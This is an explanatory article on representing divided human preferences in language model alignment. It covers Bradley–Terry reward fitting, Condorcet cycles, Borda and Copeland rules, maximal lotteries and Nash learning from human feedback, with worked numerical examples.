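# Representing Human Preferences as Probability Distributions in Language Model Alignment: What the Possibility Results Show

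## What does it mean to represent preferences as a probability distribution?

Developers train large language models to give answers that people prefer. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect judgements that one answer is better than another, fit a numerical score to those judgements, and adjust the model until its answers score highly. However, people often disagree about which answer is better, and a single score per answer cannot represent this disagreement. Research drawing on statistics and voting theory represents it as a probability distribution.

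The central work is *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025), accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*. It proves that no score can represent a population whose majority preferences form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. It also proves that a training method based directly on comparisons often produces a model that gives several different answers where RLHF would produce only one. "Probability distribution" has more than one meaning in this literature, and a guarantee about one kind of distribution may not hold for another.

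### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model samples its response to a prompt from a probability distribution called its policy, written π, where π(y) is the probability of response y. The formulas below all refer to a single fixed prompt, so the notation omits it.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers to produce a reference policy, π_ref. This model then writes pairs of responses to prompts, and human annotators pick the one they prefer in each pair. Comparisons are popular partly because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out.

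Developers next fit a reward model, r, which assigns a single number to each response. The customary link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that an annotator prefers response y to response y′. It is 0.5 when the two responses have equal scores, about 0.73 when y scores one point higher, and about 0.88 when y scores two points higher. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only differences between scores matter, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

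In the last phase, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise

(average reward under π) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, under π, of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. TheWEIGHT of this penalty is set by τ. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those in its training data, so a policy that differs too much from π_ref can get high scores through the reward model's mistakes.

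This problem has an exact solution. Take the reference policy and tilt it towards high reward:

q(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = τ log(q(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z. Putting this expression in place of the reward turns the whole objective into

τ log Z − τ · KL(π ‖ q).

The policy π appears only in the second term, which is smallest when π equals q. The best policy is therefore proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/τ). A one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's odds against its rival by about 2.7 when τ is 1, and by about 22,000 when τ is 0.1. As τ approaches zero, the policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. (Rafailov and colleagues write τ as β, which some other authors use for 1/τ.) The equation for r is also the basis of direct preference optimization (DPO), which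 fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

### A population that disagrees

Suppose that a user asks for advice about a family quarrel. Response y1 takes the user's side, y2 sets out both sides, and y3 recommends a counsellor. The people whose preferences matter fall into three groups:

- 40% rank y1 first, then y2, then y3;
- 30% rank y2 first, then y3, then y1;
- 30% rank y3 first, then y1, then y2.

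The 40% group and the group that favours y3 both place y1 above y2, so P(y1 ≻ y2) = 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The 40% group and the group that favours y2 both place y2 above y3, so P(y2 ≻ y3) is also 0.7. Both of the 30% groups place y3 above y1, so P(y3 ≻ y1) = 0.6. Each entry in the table is the share of people who prefer the response in the row to the response in the column.

| | y1 | y2 | y3 | Borda score |
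|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | – | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| y2 | 0.3 | – | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| y3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | – | 0.45 |

A majority prefers y1 to y2, a majority prefers y2 to y3, and a majority prefers y3 to y1. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. Each person's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only in the majority counts.

A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. This population has none, because every response loses to one of the other two. The majority margin, P(y ≻ y′) minus P(y′ ≻ y), measures how decisive a contest is. Here y1 leads y2 by 0.4, y2 leads y3 by 0.4, and y3 leads y1 by 0.2. Maximal lotteries are computed from these margins, and they resolve a cycle by randomising over responses.

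The Borda score measures how a response does on average, regardless of who wins each contest. It is the probability that a random person prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative, which for y1 is (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55. The classical version, which Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* describes, awards two points for first place among three, one for second and none for third. Under this version, y1 averages 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 points, twice its score of 0.55. y1 has the highest Borda score, even though 60% of people prefer y3 to y1.

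### Four objects that carry the name

Researchers who speak of representing preferences probabilistically may have any of four things in mind.

| Object | What it records | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | The share of people who hold each possible ranking | 40%, 30% and 30% on three rankings, zero on the other three |
| Distribution over reward functions | Weights on several complete sets of scores | Weight 0.4 on scores (2, 1, 0), 0.3 on (0, 2, 1), 0.3 on (1, 0, 2) |
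| Pairwise preference function | For each pair, the share who prefer one response to the other | 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 around the cycle |
| Policy | The probability that the model gives each response | Whatever training produces |

Voting theory usually starts from the profile. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the profile to define the pairwise preference function by adding up the shares of all rankings that place y above y′, as in the calculation above. They then treat a training method as a rule that takes this function as input and returns a policy.

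RLHF gives each response one score, while a distribution over reward functions gives it several. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose using such a distribution to reflect diverse preferences. They require the proportion of reward functions that favour a response to match the proportion of annotators who favour it. The three weighted sets of scores in the table meet this requirement exactly.

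The pairwise preference function is a collection of two-way splits, one for each pair of responses, rather than a single distribution. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) interpret P(y ≻ y′) as the probability that a randomly chosen human prefers y to y′, and train a model to predict it from the two responses together. Such a model can represent cyclic preferences.

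The policy differs from the other three because it describes the model's behaviour. Every language model has a policy, even if its training ignored disagreement, so randomness in the answers does not show that the model represents anyone's preferences.

### What each step discards

Distributions over reward functions hold the most information, since they can record how strongly people feel. Suppose the people who favour y3 care about it intensely, so their scores are (1, 0, 10) instead of (1, 0, 2). Across the population, y3's average score rises from 0.9 to 3.3, far above y1's 1.1, but all the rankings and pairwise shares stay the same. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) concludes that when people differ, no method can learn the population's average reward from anonymous comparisons.

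Passing from the profile to the pairwise function also loses information about which opinions occur together in the same person. Consider two other populations. In the first, half the people rank y1, y2, y3 and half rank y3, y2, y1. In the second, half rank y2, y3, y1 and half rank y1, y3, y2. Every pairwise share is 0.5 in both, but y2 is nobody's first choice in the first population and the first choice of half the people in the second. A training method that uses only pairwise shares cannot distinguish the two populations, and Kim and colleagues conclude that no such method can always reproduce the shares of first choices.

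The 40/30/30 population is an exception, because its pairwise shares determine how many people hold each ranking. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "y1 over y2", "y2 over y3" and "y3 over y1", so the shares of people who agree with each statement add up to at most 2. Here they add up to exactly 2, so everyone must hold one of the three rankings in the example, and the pairwise shares then fix the split at 40%, 30% and 30%. Most sets of pairwise shares are compatible with more than one distribution of rankings.

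Replacing pairwise shares with a single score per response is a harsher simplification. Ten responses have 45 pairwise shares, but their scores have only nine independent differences. If annotators compare all three pairs in the example equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.13 for y1, 0 for y2 and −0.13 for y3. These scores imply that 53% prefer y1 to y2, 53% prefer y2 to y3 and 57% prefer y1 to y3. The true shares are 70%, 70% and 40%. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that in such cases the fit finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true pairwise shares in KL divergence, giving more weight to the pairs that annotators compared more often.

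The fitted rewards preserve the order of the Borda scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof, assuming unlimited data and a reward that can be set freely for each response. At the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate must equal its average actual win rate, which is its Borda score. The predicted rate rises with the response's reward, so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward. The averages are taken over the alternatives that annotators actually saw, so if y1 were mostly compared with y3, its score would fall towards 0.4.

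Training then converts the scores back into probabilities. If the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, the optimal policy at τ = 1 gives roughly 38% to y1, 33% to y2 and 29% to y3. At τ = 0.1, it gives them 75%, 20% and 5%. The population is the same in both cases, so the spread of the answers here reflects the developer's choice of τ far more than the shares of people who want each response.

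### Disagreement between people and noise within one person

A probability such as P(y1 ≻ y2) = 0.7 can arise in two ways. People may have different fixed preferences, as in the example, where 70% always prefer y1 and 30% always prefer y2. Or everyone may be alike, and each person, asked repeatedly, would choose y1 seven times in ten. The Bradley–Terry model fits the second interpretation most naturally because it has one underlying set of scores, which annotators perceive with error. Liu, Long and colleagues use the first and assume that every individual has a strict ranking. The distinction matters in practice because a developer would want to average out noise but might want to preserve lasting differences of opinion.

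Ordinary data cannot show which reading is right. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this for anonymous comparisons in which each annotator must pick a side. An even split is equally consistent with a population in which everyone answers at random, one with two fixed camps, and one in which nobody has a preference but the interface forces a choice. Letting annotators abstain would reveal the last case.

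Asking the same person twice distinguishes lasting disagreement between people from randomness in each person's choices. If 70% of people always choose y1 and the rest never do, two different people disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), while one person asked twice never disagrees with themselves. If everyone chooses y1 with probability 0.7 each time, both rates are 42%. The gap between the two rates measures the lasting part of the disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues checked their results on synthetic data only, so they show how to measure lasting disagreement but not how much of it real datasets contain.

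Evidence from annotators suggests that noise is substantial. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of ratings that the same person had given to the same or nearly the same item on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs. One annotator rated the same reply to a greeting three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 points. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, 16.7% of the ratings of equivalent prompts moved by more than 30 points when only the wording changed, although this figure comes from only three pairs of prompts. These differences in ratings do not translate directly into errors in pairwise choices.

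The noise in PluriHarms' ratings did not cancel out. The less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The share of people who prefer one response to another can therefore be systematically biased when it mixes firm opinions with unstable ones, however many people contribute.

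In real populations, people presumably differ in their preferences and also choose inconsistently. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, model both by giving each person their own utilities and having each choice follow a Bradley–Terry formula based on them. The noise in a person's choices then reveals how strong their preference is, because someone who picks y1 nine times in ten has a larger gap in utility than someone who picks it six times in ten. Measuring this requires asking the same person about the same pair repeatedly, and public data contain few such repeats. The January 2024 dataset of LM Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two models, held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes per person across all prompts and models.

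## When can a single reward score represent a divided population?

In the 40/30/30 population, the best Bradley–Terry fit gets all three pairwise shares wrong. Liu and colleagues set a much easier test, in which the scores only have to put each pair in the right order. They say that a reward r captures a population's preferences if, for any two different responses,

P(y ≻ y′) > 1/2 implies r(y) > r(y′).

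The response that most people prefer only needs a higher score than its rival, whether 51% or 99% of people prefer it. This definition covers Bradley–Terry and every other model that gives each response one number, so if no scores can represent a population under this definition, none can under a stricter one.

Their Theorem 2.1 assumes that there are at least three responses and that no pair splits people exactly in half. Under these assumptions, some reward captures the population's preferences if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

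### Why cycles are the only obstacle

No reward can capture preferences that form a cycle. In the 40/30/30 population, the reward would need r(y1) > r(y2), r(y2) > r(y3) and r(y3) > r(y1), which together make r(y1) greater than itself. The same contradiction arises for a cycle of any length.

For the other direction, we assume that there is no cycle and build the reward. We first put the responses in a list where each one beats the next by majority. We start with one response and add the others one at a time, inserting each just before the first response in the list that it beats, or at the end if it beats none. Because there are no ties, every response before the new one beats it, so each response in the list still beats the next.

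This procedure produces a list for any population, even one with cycles. For the 40/30/30 population, it can produce the list y1, y2, y3, although y3 beats y1. If there are no cycles, a later response cannot beat an earlier one, because the responses from the earlier one to the later one would then form a cycle. So without cycles, each response beats every response after it. Scoring the n responses from n down to 1 in list order then gives a reward that captures the preferences.

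The response at the top of the list is a Condorcet winner, so a population without cycles always has one. A population with cycles can also have one, because a response can beat all the others while three of those others form a cycle. No reward can fully represent such a population, but a reward could still rank the winner first.

Liu and colleagues also show that any cycle contains a cycle of three responses. Suppose the shortest cycle runs from y1 through y2 and so on to yr and back to y1, with r greater than three. If yr beat y2, the responses from y2 to yr would form a shorter cycle, so y2 must beat yr. Since y1 beats y2 and yr beats y1, the responses y1, y2 and yr form a cycle. Checking the 120 possible triples is therefore enough to determine whether a reward can capture preferences over ten responses.

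This shortcut requires that no two responses tie. Suppose four people hold the rankings y1 y2 y3 y4, y2 y3 y4 y1, y3 y4 y1 y2 and y4 y1 y2 y3. Each response beats the next by three votes to one, and y4 beats y1 by the same margin, so the four responses form a cycle. But y1 ties with y3 and y2 ties with y4, so no three responses form a cycle.

### How this differs from Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem also concerns collective rankings of three or more options. Arrow proved that no rule can turn every possible profile into a collective ranking while meeting three conditions. The first, unanimity, requires that if everyone prefers y to y′, the collective ranking must place y above y′. The second, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that the collective order of y and y′ depend only on how individuals order those two. The third is that no single person's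 ranking always prevails. Liu and colleagues cite a later variant by Robert Wilson that does not assume unanimity.

Arrow's theorem covers every possible rule but requires the rule to work for every population. Theorem 2.1 considers only majority voting on each pair and examines one population at a time. Majority voting on pairs has all three of Arrow's properties, so by Arrow's theorem it must fail to produce a ranking for some profiles. Theorem 2.1 identifies these as the profiles with cycles. Liu and colleagues prove that such profiles are very common under a standard random model when there are many responses.

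Theorem 2.1 does not apply to a population without cycles. A rule can avoid Arrow's theorem only by giving up one of the properties or by returning something other than a ranking, such as a lottery, to which related theorems apply.

Theorem 2.1 assumes that a reward should agree with the majority on every pair. Someone who cares about average utility could reject this assumption, since a small minority with strong preferences may have more at stake than a majority that cares little. Average utility gives each response a single number, so it can never form a cycle. The theorem rules out a score that follows every majority, but it leaves open whether a score could represent people's average welfare.

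### What Bradley–Terry training does when its model is false

The theorem establishes whether a suitable reward exists, but training may not find it. If data is unlimited and each response's score can vary independently, training produces the Borda ranking whether or not the population's preferences contain a cycle. Halpern and colleagues derive this by differentiating the training loss.

Let D be the distribution from which developers draw the responses that they compare, and let σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Training minimises

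L(r) = −Σ D(y) D(z) P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. Consider a single pair, y and z. Its contribution to the loss changes with r(y) at a rate proportional to

σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z),

which is the predicted share minus the true share. At the minimum, these differences must cancel out across all of y's opponents:

Σ D(z) P(y ≻ z) = Σ D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)).

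The left side is y's Borda score. (Comparing y with itself counts as 1/2 on both sides, so that the sums cover the same responses for every y.) The right side equals f(r(y)), where f(t) = Σ D(z) σ(t − r(z)). Since f is the same for every response and increases with t, the rewards rank responses in the same order as the Borda scores.

The proof assumes that the best-fitting scores are finite. When everyone prefers one response to all the others, the fit keeps improving as that response's score grows, so there is no finite best fit. Adding a small penalty of λD(y)r(y)²/2 for each response makes the best fit finite. The right side becomes f(r(y)) + λr(y), which still rises with r(y), so the fitted scores still rank responses by Borda score.

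Halpern and colleagues trace the balance between predicted and actual win rates to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. In RLHF, this balance means that, without the KL penalty, the trained model always gives the response with the highest Borda score. Kim and colleagues call this procedure the maximal Borda rule.

In the 40/30/30 population, the Borda ranking y1, y2, y3 puts y1 above y3, although 60% prefer y3 to y1. The majority preferences form a cycle, so any ranking contradicts at least one of them, and the fit contradicts the one with the narrowest majority.

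### Five labellers and a missed winner

Borda scores can also contradict majority preferences when those preferences contain no cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two labellers rank y1 first, then y2, then y3, and three rank y3 first, then y1, then y2. The table shows the share of labellers who prefer each row's response to each column's, along with each response's Borda score, number of majority contests won, and best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward when all pairs are equally common.

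| | y1 | y2 | y3 | Borda score | Majority wins | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | – | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.55 |
| y2 | 0 | – | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| y3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 0.6 | 2 | 1.24 |

The Condorcet winner is y3, which is also the first choice of three labellers out of five. Scores of 3 for y3, 2 for y1 and 1 for y2 would capture the majority preferences, but Bradley–Terry training ranks y1 first. Its rewards imply that 58% prefer y1 to y3, when only 40% do. Optimising the policy then magnifies the error. If the reference policy gives the three responses equal probability and τ is 0.1, the trained model chooses y1 about 95% of the time.

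One argument for choosing y1 is that no labeller ranks it last, while two rank y3 last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses over those with narrower majority support. They also report the standard criticism that Borda rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

The influence of y2, which is nobody's first choice, is harder to defend. If the three labellers who favour y3 swap their lower two choices, so that they rank y3, y2, y1, then y1's Borda score falls to 0.4 and y3 moves into first place. This happens even though none of the five labellers has changed the order in which they rank y1 and y3. Bradley–Terry training therefore lacks Arrow's independence property.

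The result can change even if all five labellers keep their original rankings. If y2 makes up a share s of the responses that developers sample for comparison, y1's lead over y3 in Borda score is 0.5s − 0.1. So y1 comes first only when y2 makes up more than 20% of the sample. A language model that often produced paraphrases of y2 could push y2's share above 20%.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved that ordinary Bradley–Terry training is sensitive to near-duplicate responses. Their remedy, which Halpern and colleagues describe, gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, so adding another paraphrase barely changes the rewards. Developers must still choose how to measure closeness, and that choice affects the outcome.

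### Majority-vote labels

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice if it can miss a Condorcet winner. They answer that developers rarely give it the shares in the table, because a second opinion on every pair would double the cost of labelling. They therefore assume that exactly one labeller judges each pair of responses. Different people may judge different pairs, and one person's judgements may even form a cycle.

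Under this assumption, every recorded share is 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score is the proportion of its contests that it wins. Ranking by number of wins is the Copeland rule, a voting method that always puts a Condorcet winner first because only that response wins every contest. In this setting, standard reward training therefore gives the Condorcet winner of the recorded comparisons the highest reward whenever there is one.

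However, the winner in the data may not be the winner in the population. Suppose that developers draw one of the five labellers at random for each pair, with replacement. The label for y1 against y2 is certain, and y3 wins each of its two contests with probability 0.6. In the data, y3, the true Condorcet winner, wins only 36% of the time, while y1 wins 40% of the time and a cycle occurs 24% of the time. The result of Xiao and colleagues therefore guarantees faithfulness to the labels, which only weakly explains success with a divided public.

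Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental" and propose a version that works with several labellers. Developers take a majority vote on each pair and train on a single label for the winner. If every labeller has a complete ranking and each response has its own free score, this method ranks responses by the Copeland rule. It always finds a Condorcet winner if one exists, reproduces the majority ranking when there is one, and respects unanimous preferences. In the five-labeller example, y3 has two wins, y1 has one and y2 has none, so the method ranks them correctly.

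The labels in this example are perfectly consistent, so no finite set of rewards fits them best. The rewards approach the correct order as training continues, and a small penalty on large rewards also produces that order.

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems already reduce annotators' judgements to majority votes and treat dissenting judgements as noise. This discards the size of each majority, so a 51% win counts as much as a unanimous one. It also doesn't remove cycles. In the 40/30/30 population, each response wins one contest, so all three get the same reward. The optimal policy is then the reference policy for any τ, and the comparisons have no effect on the model's answers.

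### When the scores cannot move freely

All the guarantees so far assume that each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model computes scores from features of the text, so it can score responses that no one has compared. Its scores are therefore not independent, because changing the weight on a feature changes the score of every response that has that feature.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) show in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the resulting errors can violate even unanimity. They study rewards of the form r(y) = θ1x1 + θ2x2 + …, where the x's are fixed features of the response y and training sets the weights θ. They assume that each person's ranking comes from some set of weights, so the model could represent any one person's ranking perfectly.

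Their construction starts with three responses that have two features each: a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). If 70% of people rank them a, b, c from best to worst and 30% rank them in reverse, every pairwise comparison splits 70 to 30. The best Bradley–Terry fit then spaces the scores evenly, which requires weights of about 0.58 on the first feature and 0 on the second.

Each response now gets a near-copy. The copies of a and b, called a′ and b′, have less of the first feature by a small amount ε. The copy of c, called c′, has features (−ε, ε/2). The 70% now rank the six responses a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, and the 30% rank them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. Weights of (1, 4) produce the majority's ranking, and weights of (−1, 0) produce the minority's.

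Everyone prefers c′ to c, the majority because it has more of the second feature and the minority because it has less of the first. But when ε is small, the fitted weights stay close to 0.58 and 0, because the comparisons between a, b and c dominate the loss. With these weights, c′ gets a reward of about −0.58ε and c gets 0, so the trained model ranks c above c′. It also fails to reproduce the majority's ranking, although other weights would.

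Ge and colleagues prove that such examples exist for a broad family of loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss, but they do not estimate how often the failure happens. Real annotators are rarely unanimous, and developers usually train the features along with the weights. However, Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, extended the result to richer classes of reward functions, so more flexible models do not remove the problem.

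Majority-vote labels are only a partial remedy. Ge and colleagues prove that these labels restore the majority ranking whenever some set of weights can produce it. But they also prove that, with linear rewards, any method that uses only the winner of each majority contest must sometimes violate unanimity. The stronger guarantee that Xiao and colleagues give for majority labels therefore depends on being able to set each response's score independently.

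Ge and colleagues propose a rule that avoids both failures by also using which preferences are unanimous. It considers only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among these, it gives first place to the response with the most majority wins, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. Solving a series of small linear programs is enough to compute the ranking efficiently. The rule still returns a single ranking, so it must overrule some majority whenever majority preferences form a cycle.

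## How does a lottery over responses get around majority cycles?

When majority preferences form a cycle, whichever response a model gives, a majority prefers another. In the 40/30/30 population, a model that always gives y1 loses to y3 by 60% to 40%. A model can avoid such a defeat by choosing its response at random, giving y1 with probability 0.4, y2 with probability 0.2 and y3 with probability 0.4. Whatever a rival model answers, a random person is then equally likely to prefer either model's response, so no other policy beats this one.

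This mixture is a maximal lottery, a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average in majority margin. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) traces the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and credits Peter Fishburn with the first in-depth study, in 1984. The paper describes a maximal lottery as a randomised version of a Condorcet winner. Unlike a Condorcet winner, a maximal lottery always exists.

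### Why an unbeaten lottery always exists

A model and a rival can play a game in which each chooses a response without seeing the other's choice. The majority margin m(y, y′) is P(y ≻ y′) − P(y′ ≻ y). If the model gives y and the rival gives y′, the model gains m(y, y′) and the rival loses the same amount, so the game is zero-sum. The table shows the model's payoffs for the 40/30/30 population.

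| | Rival gives y1 | Rival gives y2 | Rival gives y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives y1 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Model gives y2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Model gives y3 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |

Both players may randomise. If the model uses policy π and the rival uses π′, the model's average payoff is

m(π, π′) = Σ π(y) π′(y′) m(y, y′),

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses. A maximin strategy is a policy π whose worst payoff, over all possible rivals, is as high as possible. A maximal lottery is a maximin strategy of this game. To find a policy's worst payoff, it is enough to check rivals that always give the same response, because the payoff against a mixture is an average of the payoffs against its parts.

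Without randomisation, the player who commits first is at a disadvantage. If the model commits first, its safest choice is y1, and the rival replies with y3 and wins by 0.2. If the rival commits first, its safest choice is also y1, and the model wins by 0.2. In 1928, John von Neumann proved that this disadvantage disappears in any finite zero-sum game when players can commit to probabilities instead of single choices:

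max over π of min over π′ of m(π, π′) = min over π′ of max over π of m(π, π′).

This common value, v, must be zero. Exchanging the two players reverses the sign of every payoff, because m(y, y′) = −m(y′, y), so the right side equals −v and v = −v. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives this symmetry as the reason the game's value is always zero. The best worst-case payoff is therefore zero, so a maximin strategy never loses on average.

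There is usually only one maximal lottery. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) reports that it is always unique when the number of voters is odd and all have strict preferences, and that margins allowing more than one are negligibly rare. In the simplest exception, two responses tie with each other and beat all the rest, so any mixture of the two is a maximal lottery.

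### Solving a three-way cycle

For three responses in a cycle, a short calculation gives the lottery. Suppose that y1 beats y2 by a margin a, y2 beats y3 by b, and y3 beats y1 by c. A lottery with probabilities p1, p2 and p3 is unbeaten if it satisfies three conditions:

- against y1: c·p3 − a·p2 ≥ 0;
- against y2: a·p1 − b·p3 ≥ 0;
- against y3: b·p2 − c·p1 ≥ 0.

Multiply the left sides by b, c and a respectively and add them up. All the terms cancel, so the total is zero. None of the three left sides is negative, so each of them must be exactly zero. Solving the resulting equations gives

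p1 : p2 : p3 = b : c : a.

Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the 40/30/30 population, the margins a and b are 0.4 and c is 0.2. They happen to add up to 1, so the probabilities are 0.4 for y1, 0.2 for y2 and 0.4 for y3.

We can check this against a rival that always gives y1. The model also gives y1 40% of the time, which is a tie. It gives y2 20% of the time and loses by 0.4, and it gives y3 40% of the time and wins by 0.2. Its average margin is 0.2 × (−0.4) + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.

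Random dictatorship draws one person at random and returns that person's first choice. It would therefore give y1 with probability 0.4 and y2 and y3 with probability 0.3 each, the shares of people who rank each response first. A model that always gives y1 would beat random dictatorship by 53% to 47%. The maximal lottery avoids this loss by giving y3, which beats y1, more often than random dictatorship does, and y2 less often.

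The probabilities in a maximal lottery are therefore set so that no response beats the lottery on average, and a response's probability can move in the opposite direction to its popularity. Suppose 5% of the population, all from the group that ranks y1 first, move y2 above y1. The share who rank y1 first falls from 40% to 35%, and y1's margin over y2 falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The other margins stay the same, so the new lottery is (0.4, 0.2, 0.3) divided by 0.9, and y1's probability rises from 40% to 44%.

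Whether people would accept a random choice depends on the decision. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, concede that lotteries would be highly controversial in a presidential election. They find lotteries more suitable for choices that recur often, such as which song an internet radio station plays next, because the results even out over time. They also suggest reading the probabilities as shares of time or money. A language model that answers similar prompts many times also makes recurring choices, although a user who asks once gets only one draw.

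### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues brought this kind of game to language models with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF). Developers use a trained model of P(y ≻ y′) to find the policy that does best against its strongest rival:

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a random person prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. The solution, π*, is a Nash equilibrium, so if both models use it, neither can raise its win rate by changing only its own policy.

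Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that this policy is the maximal lottery. If everyone has strict preferences, P(y′ ≻ y) is 1 − P(y ≻ y′), so the majority margin is 2P(y ≻ y′) − 1. Averaging over both models' responses gives

m(π, π′) = 2P(π ≻ π′) − 1.

Doubling a payoff and subtracting 1 doesn't change which policy has the best worst case, so the two games have the same solutions. Halpern and colleagues state this equivalence for a fixed prompt, finitely many possible responses and no KL penalty. Capping the length of responses makes the number of possible responses finite, though still far too large to list.

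The proof also covers people who are indifferent between two responses, by counting half of them on each side. If indifferent annotators choose at random when they must pick, ordinary comparison data already splits them this way. But annotators may tend to choose whichever response they see first, so Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend randomising the order.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) questions whether the worst case is the right target. NLHF trains a model to do well against an adversarial opponent, which makes it more pessimistic than reward-based training and may not suit a generative model. In the 40/30/30 population, the maximal lottery wins exactly half the time against every policy, even a poor one. Always answering y1 would win 53% of the time against a model that gives the three responses equally often. However, a majority would prefer y3 to y1, whereas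 no policy beats the lottery more than half the time.

### An experiment with three colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared the two approaches on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. They trained one copy with standard RLHF and another with self-play preference optimization, which aims for the maximal lottery. They asked the model to name its favourite colour, simulated the preferences of several populations, and drew 2,048 comparisons for each. They set the KL penalty to zero.

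One population had the same rankings as the five labellers in the earlier example, with colours in place of y1, y2 and y3. RLHF almost always chose the colour with the highest Borda score, while the lottery method almost always chose the Condorcet winner. Another population was split evenly among the three rankings of a cycle. The lottery method chose each colour about a third of the time, but RLHF settled on a single colour, which was arbitrary because all three had practically the same Borda score.

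The result for the cycle is weaker evidence than it looks. Maura-Rivero and colleagues encouraged exploration during the lottery training by rewarding varied answers and making 10% of each batch a uniform sample of the three colours. Both measures push a model towards equal probabilities, which is the correct answer for an even cycle. They did not override the preference data, since the model still converged on the Condorcet winner in the other population. An uneven cycle, such as 40/30/30, would be a better test because its maximal lottery is not uniform.

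### When the lottery gives only one response

Liu and colleagues ask when NLHF gives more than one response. Game theorists call a strategy pure if it always makes the same choice and mixed if it randomises. They prove (Theorem 3.1) that, if no two responses tie, a pure equilibrium exists if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. In that case, the only equilibrium is for both models to always give the winner.

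The proof has three steps.

- Suppose that always giving y* is an equilibrium strategy. The game's value is an even split, so y* must win at least half the time against every response. With no ties, it must win more than half the time against every other response, so it is a Condorcet winner.
- Conversely, suppose that y* is a Condorcet winner. No policy can win more than half the time against it, so neither model can gain by switching from y*.
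- Now suppose that some other policy π is also an equilibrium strategy. Against π, always giving y* ties whenever π gives y* and has a majority whenever π gives anything else. It therefore wins more than half the time overall, so π cannot be an equilibrium strategy.

Much of this was already known in other fields. Liu and colleagues credit a 2012 paper by Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper with a similar condition for pure equilibria in symmetric zero-sum games, and present the uniqueness result as their own. But Brandl and colleagues had already stated in 2015 that a maximal lottery puts all its probability on one option exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, and that the lottery is then unique. The theorem contributes to alignment by showing what this means for a trained model's answers.

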